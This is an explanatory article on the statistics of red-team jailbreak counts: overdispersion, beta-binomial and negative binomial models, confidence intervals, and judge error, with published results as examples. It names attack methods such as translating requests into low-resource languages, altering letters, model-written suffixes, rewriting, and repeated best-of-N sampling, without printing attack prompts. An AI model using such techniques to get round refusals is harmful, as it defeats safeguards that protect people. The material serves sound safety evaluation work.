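# Overdispersed jailbreak counts: how differences between prompts change what a red-team success rate can prove

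## Red-team counts, success rates and the Poisson assumption

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past such a refusal. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it in a glossary of attacks on machine learning as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Red teaming is a broader, structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by attacking it. Some red teams look only for examples, since a single working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists. Others attack the model hundreds or thousands of times and report the share of attacks that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that researchers routinely use such shares to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a fix has worked. How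 much the share can prove depends on whether the successes were spread evenly over all the prompts or fell mostly on a few.

The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that safeguards need urgent improvement because the leading models are already highly capable in areas such as biological weapons and offensive cybersecurity. Several leading models do not meet the leaderboard's minimal standard, which requires only that developers have reasonable defences against a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks.

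### Attempts, judges and success rates

An attempt is one run of an attack prompt against the model. Each prompt may have a different chance of success. Depending on the study, a prompt is a harmful request or the finished text of an attack, and an evaluator may try it once or many times. After each attempt, a judge decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model following written instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts.

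Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured how often eight models with publicly available weights gave unsafe responses. They sent the models 264 harmful requests, first unchanged and then in versions reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the reworked ones. A group of language models judged the responses, and the researchers calibrated these judges using 859 responses labelled by people. Nine reviewers independently labelled the same 40 of those responses and reached an agreement of 0.88 on the final verdict, where 1 would be perfect. Even after calibration, the automated judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe.

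The choice of judge can affect a measured success rate more than anything else. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three models. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A rule that counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success gave this attack 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A language model that also checked how specific and convincing the answer was gave it 4 (2.7%). The researchers reviewed 50 of the disputed responses for one of the models and found that 31 were useless because they merely translated the request back into English.

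Judging errors do more damage when successes are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected ASR as TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a), where a is the true rate, TPR is the share of true successes the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly flags as successes. If the true rate is 1%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures, the expected ASR is 1.9%, and just over half of the reported successes are false alarms. A better statistical model would not fix these errors, so the calculations below assume the judge's verdicts are correct.

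Researchers also use "ASR" for different quantities. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes an ASR averaged over all attempts from ASR@N, which counts a request as broken if any of N attempts on it succeeds. The two can differ widely. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 independent attempts, since 1 − 0.99^90 ≈ 0.60. They add that this calculation need not hold when requests differ in difficulty. Those differences cause most of the problems with success rates.

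### Binomial and Poisson counts

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance θ of success, and that the result of one attempt has no bearing on any other. The number of successes in n attempts then follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly k successes is

P(k) = C(n, k) θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n attempts succeed. The mean count is nθ. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is nθ(1 − θ), because each attempt has variance θ(1 − θ) and the variances of independent attempts add.

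When attempts are many and successes rare, the product λ = nθ is nearly all that matters. Hold λ fixed and let n grow, so that θ = λ/n shrinks. The probability of no success at all, (1 − λ/n)^n, tends to e^(−λ). Going from k successes to k + 1 multiplies the probability by (n − k)θ / [(k + 1)(1 − θ)], and this factor tends to λ/(k + 1). Starting from e^(−λ) and multiplying upwards gives the Poisson distribution:

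P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

For 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the binomial and Poisson formulas give nearly the same probabilities. The binomial formula gives 36.6% for no successes and 37.0% for exactly one, while the Poisson formula gives 36.8% for both.

The binomial variance is the mean multiplied by 1 − θ. In the same limit, θ shrinks and this factor approaches 1, so a Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. NIST's *Poisson Distribution* gives the mean as λ and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, as √λ. An evaluator who expects 100 successes should therefore expect the total to vary by about 10 in either direction from one evaluation to the next.

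This gives a simple check on the assumption. Take the success counts of the separate prompts, each attempted equally often, and divide their variance by their mean. The result is the variance-to-mean ratio, or VMR. It is 1 for a Poisson process and a shade below 1 for binomial counts with a small θ. Statisticians call the counts overdispersed when they vary more than the assumed model allows, which for Poisson counts means a VMR above 1. (How differences between prompts raise the variance has a formula of its own, which needs a little more machinery.)

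Both distributions require independent attempts with the same chance of success. The textbook chapter *Statistical Intervals for a Poisson Distribution* gives the example of flaws on the surface of a product, where the units must all be the same size and the flaws must occur at random, independently and at a constant rate. In a red-team log, the equivalent of equal size is that every prompt is equally likely to work. This is a strong assumption, because it gives a request for a rude joke the same chance of success as a request for a nerve agent.

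### Two logs with the same success rate

Two invented logs each contain 100 prompts with 100 attempts per prompt, and 100 of the 10,000 attempts in each log succeed. An evaluator would report an ASR of 1% for both.

In the scattered log, the successes fell at random. Of the 100 prompts, 36 never worked, 38 worked once, 18 twice, 6 three times and 2 four times, so the mean count is 1. The squared distances from the mean add up to 96. Dividing by 99 (one less than the number of prompts, as is usual for a sample) gives a variance of 0.97. The VMR is therefore also 0.97, close to the value of 1 expected from a Poisson process.

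In the concentrated log, one prompt worked on all 100 attempts and the other 99 never worked. The mean is again 1. Each of the 99 failing prompts is 1 away from the mean and the working prompt is 99 away, so the squared distances add up to 99 + 9,801 = 9,900. Dividing by 99 gives a variance of 100 and a VMR of 100. Chance does not explain this log, because a prompt with a 1% success probability would succeed 100 times in a row with probability 10^(−200).

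If each log shows its model's true success rates, every prompt has a 1% chance of working on each attempt in the scattered model, while in the concentrated model one prompt in a hundred always works and the rest never do. A hundred failures do not quite prove that a prompt never works, but the bounds on prompts without a success address that. Under this assumption, the chance that an attacker gets at least one harmful response is as follows.

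| What the attacker does | Scattered model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt on a random prompt | 1% | 1% |
| 100 attempts, with a new random prompt each time | 63% | 63% |
| 100 attempts on one random prompt | 63% | 1% |
| One attempt on a prompt that worked before | 1% | 100% |

Someone attacking the scattered model benefits greatly from repeated attempts, however they choose their prompts. Against the concentrated model, retrying a bad prompt doesn't help, so the attacker has to find the one that works. Whoever finds it can post it online, and it will work every time for everyone who copies it.

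The middle rows are an instance of a general result in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). If every attempt uses a fresh random request and a fresh attack prompt, the chance of a success within N attempts depends only on the mean success rate. If all the attempts go to one request, it also depends on how the success probabilities spread around that mean.

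Real models show a milder form of the effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 sampling settings. The ASR for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Many prompts had become less likely to work, while others had gone from almost no chance of success to a slightly larger one, so the pattern shifted from concentrated towards scattered with little change in the average.

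### Confidence intervals and upper bounds

An ASR uses the attempts in a log to estimate a success probability that nobody observes directly. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it to the survival rate in a clinical trial, where doctors care about the patients in the trial partly as a guide to patients in general. A confidence interval puts a margin around the estimate. NIST's *What are confidence intervals?* explains that if an evaluator sampled the same population many times and computed an interval at the usual 95% level each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A one-sided interval has only one bound. For safety, the upper bound is the useful one because it supports a statement such as "the success rate is at most 1.2%".

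The most common formula takes the observed rate p and adds and subtracts z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 100 successes in 10,000 attempts the square root is 0.000995, the margin is about 0.2 percentage points, and the interval runs from 0.80% to 1.20%. For a one-sided 95% upper bound z falls to 1.645, and the bound is 1.16%. NIST's *Confidence intervals* favours a formula due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, whose lower limit can never be negative, and this gives 0.82% to 1.21%. With a hundred successes the choice between them hardly matters. (With no successes it matters very much, because the common formula then gives a margin of zero.)

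All of these calculations use only the number of successes and the number of attempts, so the scattered and concentrated logs get the same interval. For the concentrated log, that interval is badly wrong. Suppose the evaluator drew its 100 prompts at random from a large pool in which one prompt in a hundred always works and the rest never work. If the evaluator repeats the exercise with 100 fresh prompts from the pool, the new set will contain no working prompt 37% of the time, exactly one 37% of the time, two 18% of the time and three or more 8% of the time. The reported ASR will be 0%, 1%, 2% or higher, and the interval around it will contain the true rate only when the ASR is 1%, which means a 95% interval is right only 37% of the time.

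If the evaluator instead repeats the exercise with the same 100 prompts, the concentrated model produces exactly 100 successes every time, so even a margin of 0.2 points is too wide. Whether the usual interval is too narrow or too wide therefore depends on both the prompts and what the evaluator wants to generalise to. The reported 1% doesn't show how much the prompts differ. The question is how an evaluator can measure that difference and work out which bound the result still supports.

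## How differences between prompts make counts overdispersed

When prompts differ in their chance of success, their success counts vary both because each attempt involves luck and because some prompts are better than others. A short calculation separates these two sources of variation and shows that the number of attempts per prompt determines how visible the differences between prompts are.

### The variance of a prompt's count

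Suppose a red team picks a prompt at random and attempts it n times. Let θ be the prompt's success probability per attempt, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of θ over all prompts. Once the prompt is chosen, its attempts are independent, so its success count Y is binomial with mean nθ and variance nθ(1 − θ).

The law of total variance says that the variance of Y is the average variance within a prompt plus the variance of the prompts' own means:

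Var(Y) = E[nθ(1 − θ)] + Var(nθ)

Here E stands for the average over prompts. The variance of the prompts' means is n²σ². For the variance within a prompt, note that θ² has mean μ² + σ², so θ(1 − θ) has mean μ(1 − μ) − σ². Adding the two parts gives

Var(Y) = nμ(1 − μ) + n(n − 1)σ²

The term nμ(1 − μ) is the binomial variance the counts would have if every prompt had the average success probability. Differences between prompts add n(n − 1)σ², which is never negative, so they can only make the counts more variable. *Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (2026) splits the variance in the same way for the number of girls in a family, with families in place of prompts and children in place of attempts.

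The size of σ² is hard to judge by itself, because its largest possible value depends on μ. Since θ lies between 0 and 1, θ² is never larger than θ, and σ² can therefore be at most μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ). It gets that large only if each prompt either always works or never does. Dividing σ² by this maximum gives the intraclass correlation ρ, which runs from 0 for identical prompts to 1 for that extreme case. In terms of ρ,

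Var(Y) = nμ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

and dividing by the mean count nμ gives the variance-to-mean ratio:

VMR = (1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the concentrated log in the previous section, μ is 0.01, n is 100 and ρ is 1, so the formula gives 99. Using the sample variance instead gives 100.

In a less extreme case, 5% of prompts work on 20% of attempts and the other 95% never work. The mean rate is again 1%. With 100 attempts per prompt, the average variance within a prompt is 0.05 × 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8. The variance of θ is 0.05 × 0.2² − 0.01² = 0.0019, so the variance of the prompts' expected counts is 100² × 0.0019 = 19. The total variance is 19.8 and the mean count is 1, so the VMR is 19.8. Nearly all of the variance comes from the choice of prompt, even though no prompt works on more than 20% of attempts. Here ρ is 0.0019/0.0099, or about 0.19.

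The intraclass correlation ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts on the same prompt. If one attempt on a random prompt succeeds, the chance that the next attempt on it succeeds is μ + ρ(1 − μ). In the example, this is 20%, compared with 1% for a new random prompt.

### The excess grows with the number of attempts

The factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ grows with each extra attempt per prompt. With the same mixture of prompts as above, the VMR is 0.99 for one attempt, 2.7 for ten, 19.8 for 100 and 191 for 1,000. The VMR rises even though the model and prompts stay the same, because luck averages out over many attempts but the differences between prompts don't.

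A VMR is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts per prompt. For a small μ, ρ is roughly (VMR − 1)/(n − 1). An evaluation with ten attempts per prompt and a VMR of 3 has a ρ of about 0.22, while one with 100 attempts per prompt and a VMR of 6 has a ρ of only about 0.05. The prompts differed more in the first evaluation, even though its VMR was lower. This makes ρ better than VMR for comparing evaluations with different numbers of attempts per prompt.

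With one attempt per prompt, n − 1 is zero, so ρ drops out of the formula and the VMR is 1 − μ whatever the prompts are like. If an evaluator tries 10,000 different prompts once each, the scattered model and the concentrated model will both give about 100 successes, and no test on the log can tell them apart. The usual binomial interval for μ is still correct, provided the prompts are a random sample, but the log doesn't show what would happen if somebody tried a prompt again.

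The same thing happens in medical data. *Modeling overdispersed longitudinal binary data* describes a study of infants in Jimma, Ethiopia. As separate yes/no outcomes, the data had a mean of 0.150 and a variance of 0.128, which is necessarily 0.150 × 0.850. When the researchers grouped the repeated outcomes into counts, the variance was 2.107, which contradicted the binomial model. They saw no such conflict in a survey of young people with only two measurements each. But that is a weak test, because with two measurements the binomial variance rises by a factor of only 1 + ρ, which is 19% for the prompts in the example above.

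The German statistician Wilhelm Lexis (1837–1914) studied yearly numbers of male births using the ratio of the observed variance to the binomial variance, which he called Q (Hertz, *Lexis, Wilhelm*). The French actuary Emile Dormoy had independently constructed a similar coefficient in 1874. Lexis expected Q to be 1 if chance alone caused the fluctuations, but found that it was usually above 1 in social data. For a red-team log with the same number of attempts on each prompt, Q estimates 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and the VMR is Q(1 − μ).

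### The beta-binomial model

The variance formula holds however the success probabilities are spread. It gives no probability for a particular count, such as none or 20, because that depends on the whole distribution of θ. The usual choice is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

θ^(α − 1) (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

Its two parameters, α and β, are positive. The mean is μ = α/(α + β), so the ratio of the parameters fixes the average success rate. Their sum fixes the spread: the variance is μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1), and therefore

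ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

If α + β is large, the success probabilities cluster around the mean. If α is below 1, the density rises towards θ = 0, so many prompts hardly ever work. If β is also below 1, the density rises at both ends, and most prompts either nearly always fail or nearly always succeed.

To get the probability of k successes, multiply the binomial probability for a given θ by the beta density and integrate over θ. The powers of θ and of 1 − θ combine, and what remains is another beta integral:

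P(k) = C(n, k) B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B(a, b) is the integral of t^(a − 1)(1 − t)^(b − 1) from 0 to 1. This is the beta-binomial distribution.

A small ρ can be real and measurable. *Overdispersed and Markovian Children* fits the model to the numbers of girls in families, with α = 41.2 and β = 43.8. The chance of a girl averages 48.4%, and its standard deviation between families is 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 5.8). That makes ρ only 0.012, which would raise the variance by about 13% in families of 12 children.

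Toxicologists face a problem closer to a red team's when they count animals with tumours in untreated control groups, because the underlying tumour rate differs from study to study. In *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints*, Menssen and Rathjens (2025) use the beta-binomial variance for these counts and compare it with the simpler quasi-binomial model, which multiplies the binomial variance by the same constant for every group. The two agree when all the groups are the same size but differ otherwise, because the beta-binomial factor depends on the group size, n. If a red team gives some prompts ten attempts and others 1,000, one constant is unlikely to suit both.

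A beta-binomial model can fit the data well without showing that the beta shape is right. J. G. Skellam used the model in 1948 to study how chromosomes associate in *Brassica*, the plant genus that includes cabbage and mustard. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) tests several models on his data, where a small p-value counts against a model. The p-value was 0.044 for the binomial and 0.86 for the beta-binomial. However, two other models for correlated outcomes did at least as well, with p-values of 0.86 and over 0.99, and the paper concludes that these data can hardly distinguish between the three.

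That ambiguity matters most for unusual prompts. *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* points out that distributions can share the same mean and ρ but differ in their higher moments, which describe features such as skewness. In the earlier example, 5% of prompts work 20% of the time. A beta distribution with α = 0.042 and β = 4.17 has the same mean of 1% and the same ρ, so the VMR at 100 attempts is again 19.8. In the mixture, 95% of prompts never succeed in 100 attempts, compared with 87% under the beta distribution. No prompt in the mixture works more than 20% of the time, but under the beta distribution about one prompt in a thousand works more than half the time. An evaluator who knew only the ASR and the VMR could not tell whether such prompts exist.

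### Rare successes and the negative binomial

When successes are rare and attempts many, a Poisson distribution can stand in for the binomial count on each prompt. The prompt's expected count λ = nθ still varies from prompt to prompt. If λ follows a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over the positive numbers, the counts follow the negative binomial distribution. Write m for the mean count and r for the shape parameter of the gamma distribution, where a smaller r means more unequal prompts. Then the variance is m + m²/r, and

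VMR = 1 + m/r

The probability of no success is (1 + m/r)^(−r), and each further probability follows from the one before:

P(k + 1) = P(k) × (k + r)/(k + 1) × m/(m + r)

When β is large, a beta distribution is close to a gamma distribution with shape α, so the negative binomial's r corresponds to the beta-binomial's α.

Greenwood and Yule (1920) derived the negative binomial distribution in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* to find out whether some factory workers were more prone to accidents than others. One of their data sets covers 648 women who worked on six-inch explosive shells for five weeks. A Poisson distribution with the same mean predicts 406 women with no accidents, 189 with exactly one and about 8 with three or more. The actual numbers were 447, 132 and 26, and the negative binomial gave 442, 140 and 21. Although the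 VMR of these counts is only about 1.5, about three times as many women had three or more accidents as the Poisson distribution predicts.

Greenwood and Yule chose the gamma distribution for workers' liabilities because it was convenient. They had first tried a normal distribution, but rejected it because liabilities start at zero and should be skewed. They wrote that many skewed curves would have served, and that "no objective evidence favouring one more than another can be produced".

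They also considered another explanation, that everyone starts with the same risk but having one accident changes the chance of having another. If each accident raises that chance in the right way, the counts follow the same negative binomial distribution, so we can't tell from the counts alone which explanation is correct. A red team, however, can control its experiment. If it starts every attempt in a fresh conversation and doesn't adjust the attack after seeing a result, one success has no obvious way to cause the next. If it keeps refining whatever seemed to work, some of the extra variation may come from the refining.

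### Both tails mislead an evaluator

Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts on each prompt, the mean success rate is 1% and the VMR is 5. The mean count is then 1, so 1 + 1/r = 5 and r = 0.25. The negative binomial and Poisson distributions give the following shares of prompts.

| Successes in 100 attempts | Poisson (VMR 1) | Negative binomial (VMR 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 66.9% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 13.4% |
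| 2 to 4 | 26.1% | 13.3% |
| 5 to 9 | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| 10 or more | 0.00001% | 1.4% |

Under the Poisson distribution, the probability of ten or more successes on one prompt is about 1 in 9 million. An evaluator who relied on this distribution would attribute such a count to a bug in the judge or a duplicated log entry. Under the negative binomial, such a count is expected about once in every 70 prompts. The 6.4% of prompts with at least five successes produce just over half of all successes.

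The excess of zeros is harder to notice because it looks like good news. In an evaluation of five prompts with 100 attempts each and a mean success rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no successes is 0.7% if all prompts are alike, but 13% if the VMR is 5. A small evaluation can also easily miss the strongest prompts. Even with 20 prompts at that VMR, there is a 75% chance that none reaches ten successes.

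### How large the ratio was in a published experiment

A VMR of 5 is modest. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* fitted twelve beta distributions, one for each combination of three automated attacks, two target models and two judges. The researchers made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. One attack randomly alters the letters of a request, ADV-LLM adds text written by a trained model, and Jailbreak-R1 uses a reasoning model to rewrite the request.

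The paper reports α and β. The other figures in the table below are calculated from those values, using the formulas above with n = 100. The values of α, β, the mean rate and ρ are from the fits with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge. The last column gives the VMR with the other judge, GPT-4.1-mini following written instructions.

| Attack | Model | α, β | Mean rate μ | ρ | VMR | VMR, other judge |
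|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered letters | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81, 14.31 | 5.4% | 0.06 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64, 5.55 | 10.3% | 0.14 | 13.2 | 11.0 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99, 3.94 | 20.1% | 0.17 | 14.1 | 15.4 |
| Altered letters | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37, 2.14 | 14.7% | 0.28 | 24.9 | 26.2 |
| ADV-LLM | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.44, 0.67 | 68.2% | 0.32 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16, 0.44 | 26.7% | 0.63 | 46.1 | 46.9 |

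The VMR runs from about 6 to 47, so the standard deviation of the counts is about 2.5 to 7 times what a Poisson distribution would give. Not every beta fit was good, so the individual figures are approximate, but all twelve are far above 1. The largest is for ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini with the second judge, where the mean count is 23 successes per 100 attempts. A Poisson distribution with that mean has a standard deviation of about 5, while the fitted distribution has one of 33.

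The fitted distributions differ in shape as much as the ratios differ. For the altered letters against Llama-3.1-8B, the fit in the table puts 21% of requests below a 1% success rate and almost none above 50%. For ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini, it puts 38% below 1% and 11% above 90%, fairly close to the concentrated model.

When success rates are high, ρ or Lexis's Q gives a fairer comparison than the VMR. The ADV-LLM attack on Llama-3.1-8B has a higher ρ than the altered-letter attack on GPT-4.1-mini, but its VMR is less than half as large. The ADV-LLM attack usually works, so the factor 1 − μ in its VMR is only 0.32. At the low success rates that most safety evaluators hope to find, this factor is close to 1 and makes little difference.

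These values of ρ describe differences between requests. The researchers drew a new attack text for each attempt, so θ is an average over the texts that the attack might produce. If they had reused one text for every attempt at a request, differences in how well those texts worked would have added to the differences between prompts, and ρ would have been higher. An evaluator who uses a published ρ should check that its unit and procedure match their own.

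The models are old, too. Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini from 2025, and the paper left out the frontier models of its time because of their cost. Newer safeguards could raise or lower the VMR. For example, a developer might cut the mean rate in the first row of the table from 5.4% to 0.54%. If the new safeguard makes every request ten times less likely to succeed, the VMR at 100 attempts falls from 6.8 to 1.6. If it completely blocks a random nine in ten requests and leaves the rest unchanged, the VMR rises to 11.6.

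## Choosing which rate the evaluation should bound

An evaluator can use ρ to correct a confidence interval, but the right correction depends on what the interval should cover.

### Five quantities and how a single rate misjudges them

A red team that makes n attempts on each of K prompts might want to bound any of these quantities:

- The mean rate on the tested prompts is the average of their K success probabilities. A developer who wants to know whether a fix works against a list of known jailbreaks needs this one.
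- The mean rate in the population is the average over all the prompts from which the red team drew its sample. It is the chance that one attempt on a new random prompt succeeds.
- The share of prompts broken within N attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)^N. It describes an attacker who keeps trying.
- The success probability of the worst prompt is the largest θ. It matters most when attackers can share a prompt that works.
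- The number of successes in deployment is a count. It depends on how many attempts people make and on how often they reuse the same prompts.

The single-rate model treats every attempt, past or future, as an independent trial with the same success probability. In the earlier mixture, 5% of prompts work on 20% of attempts and the rest never work. A red team makes 100 attempts on each of 100 prompts, exactly five of which work, and measures an ASR of 1%, the expected value. The table compares the single-rate answers with the correct ones, using 95% margins.

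| Quantity | Single-rate answer | Correct answer | Error of the single-rate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate on the tested prompts | 1% ± 0.20 points | 1% ± 0.18 points | Interval too wide |
| Mean rate in the population | 1% ± 0.20 points | 1% ± 0.87 points | Interval too narrow, unless each prompt gets only one attempt |
| Share of prompts broken within 100 attempts | 63% | 5% | Too high |
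| Success probability of the worst prompt | 1% | 20% | Too low |
| Successes in deployment, with 100 attempts on each of 100 new prompts | 100 ± 20 | 100 ± 87 | Range too narrow, unless every attempt uses a new prompt |

The single-rate model overstates the share of prompts broken within N attempts whenever prompts differ and N is at least 2, as the predictions for persistent attackers will show. Reporting only the one-attempt ASR understates that share. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* warns that such rates underestimate what attackers achieve through large-scale sampling.

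The single-rate prediction would also be far too high for an experiment in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built filters that decide whether to block an input, and one missed 2% of the attacks in a test set. If every attack had a 2% chance of getting through on each try, 87% would succeed at least once in 100 tries. When the researchers allowed up to 100 queries per attack, at most 7% succeeded. The comparison is rough because the queries in the two tests may not have been equally hard to block, but most attacks evidently had a much smaller chance than 2%.

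A prompt that fails many times in a row may also still have a small chance of success. A prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt will fail 100 times in a row with probability 90%, yet it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) shows that repeated attempts therefore support only a lower bound on the share of items with any chance of success. The same applies to the share that succeeds within N attempts when N is much larger than n. A useful upper bound requires an assumption about how θ varies, such as that it follows a beta distribution.

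### Differences between prompts can narrow an interval

The pooled ASR estimates both the mean on the tested prompts and the mean in the population, but its margin of error differs between the two. If the evaluator repeats the experiment on the same K prompts, only the luck of each attempt changes. The share of successes on a prompt has variance θ(1 − θ)/n. The average of θ(1 − θ) over the prompts is μ(1 − μ) − σ², which equals μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ). Averaging over K prompts divides the variance by K, so the variance of the ASR is

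μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/(nK)

Here μ and ρ describe only the tested prompts. The binomial formula leaves out the factor 1 − ρ, so its interval is too wide whenever the prompts differ in success rate. It allows the number of working prompts to vary between repeats, but the example always has five. The total number of successes has a standard deviation of 8.9, while the binomial formula gives 9.9. When ρ is 1, as in the concentrated log, the variance is zero.

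If the evaluator draws K new prompts for each repeat, the number of working prompts does change. The variance of a single prompt's count from the previous section, divided by n² to turn the count into a share and by K for the average, gives

μ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/(nK)

The factor in square brackets is called the design effect. It is 20 in the example, so the correct margin is √20 (about 4.5) times the binomial margin.

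The binomial interval is correct when each randomly drawn prompt is tried once. Each attempt then succeeds with probability μ, however θ varies, and separate draws are independent. If the red team had used the same number of attempts to try 10,000 random prompts once each, its margin for the population mean would have been 0.20 points instead of 0.87. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the binomial formula for this case and warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent.

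The prompts must also be independent draws. Ten thousand rewordings of 20 basic ideas carry much less information than 10,000 unrelated prompts. Miller found the same problem in DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 points under the usual formula to 1.34 points.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both errors on the same data in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. For the typical model, the pooled binomial interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. At their median ρ of 0.744, the two formulas above give factors of 1.99 and 1.98. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, which explains the high ρ.

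For jailbreaks, the two errors can differ much more in size. In the published experiment described in the previous section, ρ ranged from about 0.06 to 0.63. With 100 attempts per prompt, the binomial interval for a fixed prompt set would be only 3% too wide at the lower value and about 1.6 times too wide at the upper one. For new prompts, it would be almost three times too narrow at the lower value and about eight times too narrow at the upper one. The first error is also less dangerous, because an upper bound that is too high only makes a model look worse than it is.

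### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026), draws the same distinction for AI benchmarks. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. For a red team, these correspond to the mean rate on the tested prompts and the mean rate in the population.

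One study compared three ways of calculating intervals, using 22 models and three benchmarks. The simplest takes the average score and calculates its standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The second uses several trials per question to separate luck from differences between questions. The third is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which estimates each model's ability and treats each question's difficulty as random.

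NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For benchmark accuracy, the simple intervals were much too wide. For generalized accuracy, they were valid, but repeated trials gave narrower intervals and the GLMM gave the narrowest. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could then truthfully report that one model did better on these questions without having shown that it would do better on similar ones.

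Two tasks can have the same average score but different kinds of variation. A group of models scored about 83% both on questions about small tables and on questions about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than on the logic task, but their performance varied more from one table question to another, so the table task had a higher ρ.

A GLMM gains its extra precision by making extra assumptions, as NIST acknowledges. These may be harder to check for jailbreaks than for science questions. If a red team's ASR is 1% and most prompts never work, the log contains little information about how difficult those prompts are, so the estimates depend largely on the assumed distribution of difficulty.

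### When two success rates are comparable

An evaluator who compares two models needs to estimate the same quantity for both. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of ASRs is meaningful if it has both conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each ASR accurately measures its own probability. To define those probabilities precisely, an evaluator must state what counts as a success, how likely each harmful request is, what resources the attacker has, and how attempts combine into a result for each request.

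Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model. The new method had an ASR of 89% and its rival 31%, but the new method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the rival had one. If each response to a request had only a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries would be 98%. So the two ASRs don't show which method is better. A fairer test would give the rival 392 tries too.

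Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition without any jailbreak method. They sent each of 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had tried 17 jailbreak methods on this model with about the same number of tries. The best method reached 88%, and many of the others were below 60%. The 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable because the judges were not identical, but a researcher who reports the share of requests broken within 50 tries should include plain repetition as a baseline.

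Even when two models face the same number of attempts, differences between prompts can make their ranking depend on that number. Suppose every prompt has a 1% chance of working on each attempt against model A, while 2% of prompts always work against model B and the rest never do. Model A is safer against a single attempt on a random prompt, which succeeds 1% of the time compared with 2% for model B. If an attacker tries one random prompt 100 times, model B is far safer, because the chance of at least one success is still 2%, compared with 63% for model A.

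The second condition, measurement validity, often fails because of the requests or the judge. One of the 160 supposedly harmful requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that compliance would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still bias the comparison between them. For example, if both models have a true success rate of 50%, a judge could recognise 90% of successes and wrongly flag 30% of failures for one model, but recognise 76% of successes and wrongly flag 16% of failures for the other. It would be right 80% of the time on each, but the expected ASRs would be 60% and 46%. Real judges can even rank models in opposite orders. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based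 judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%.

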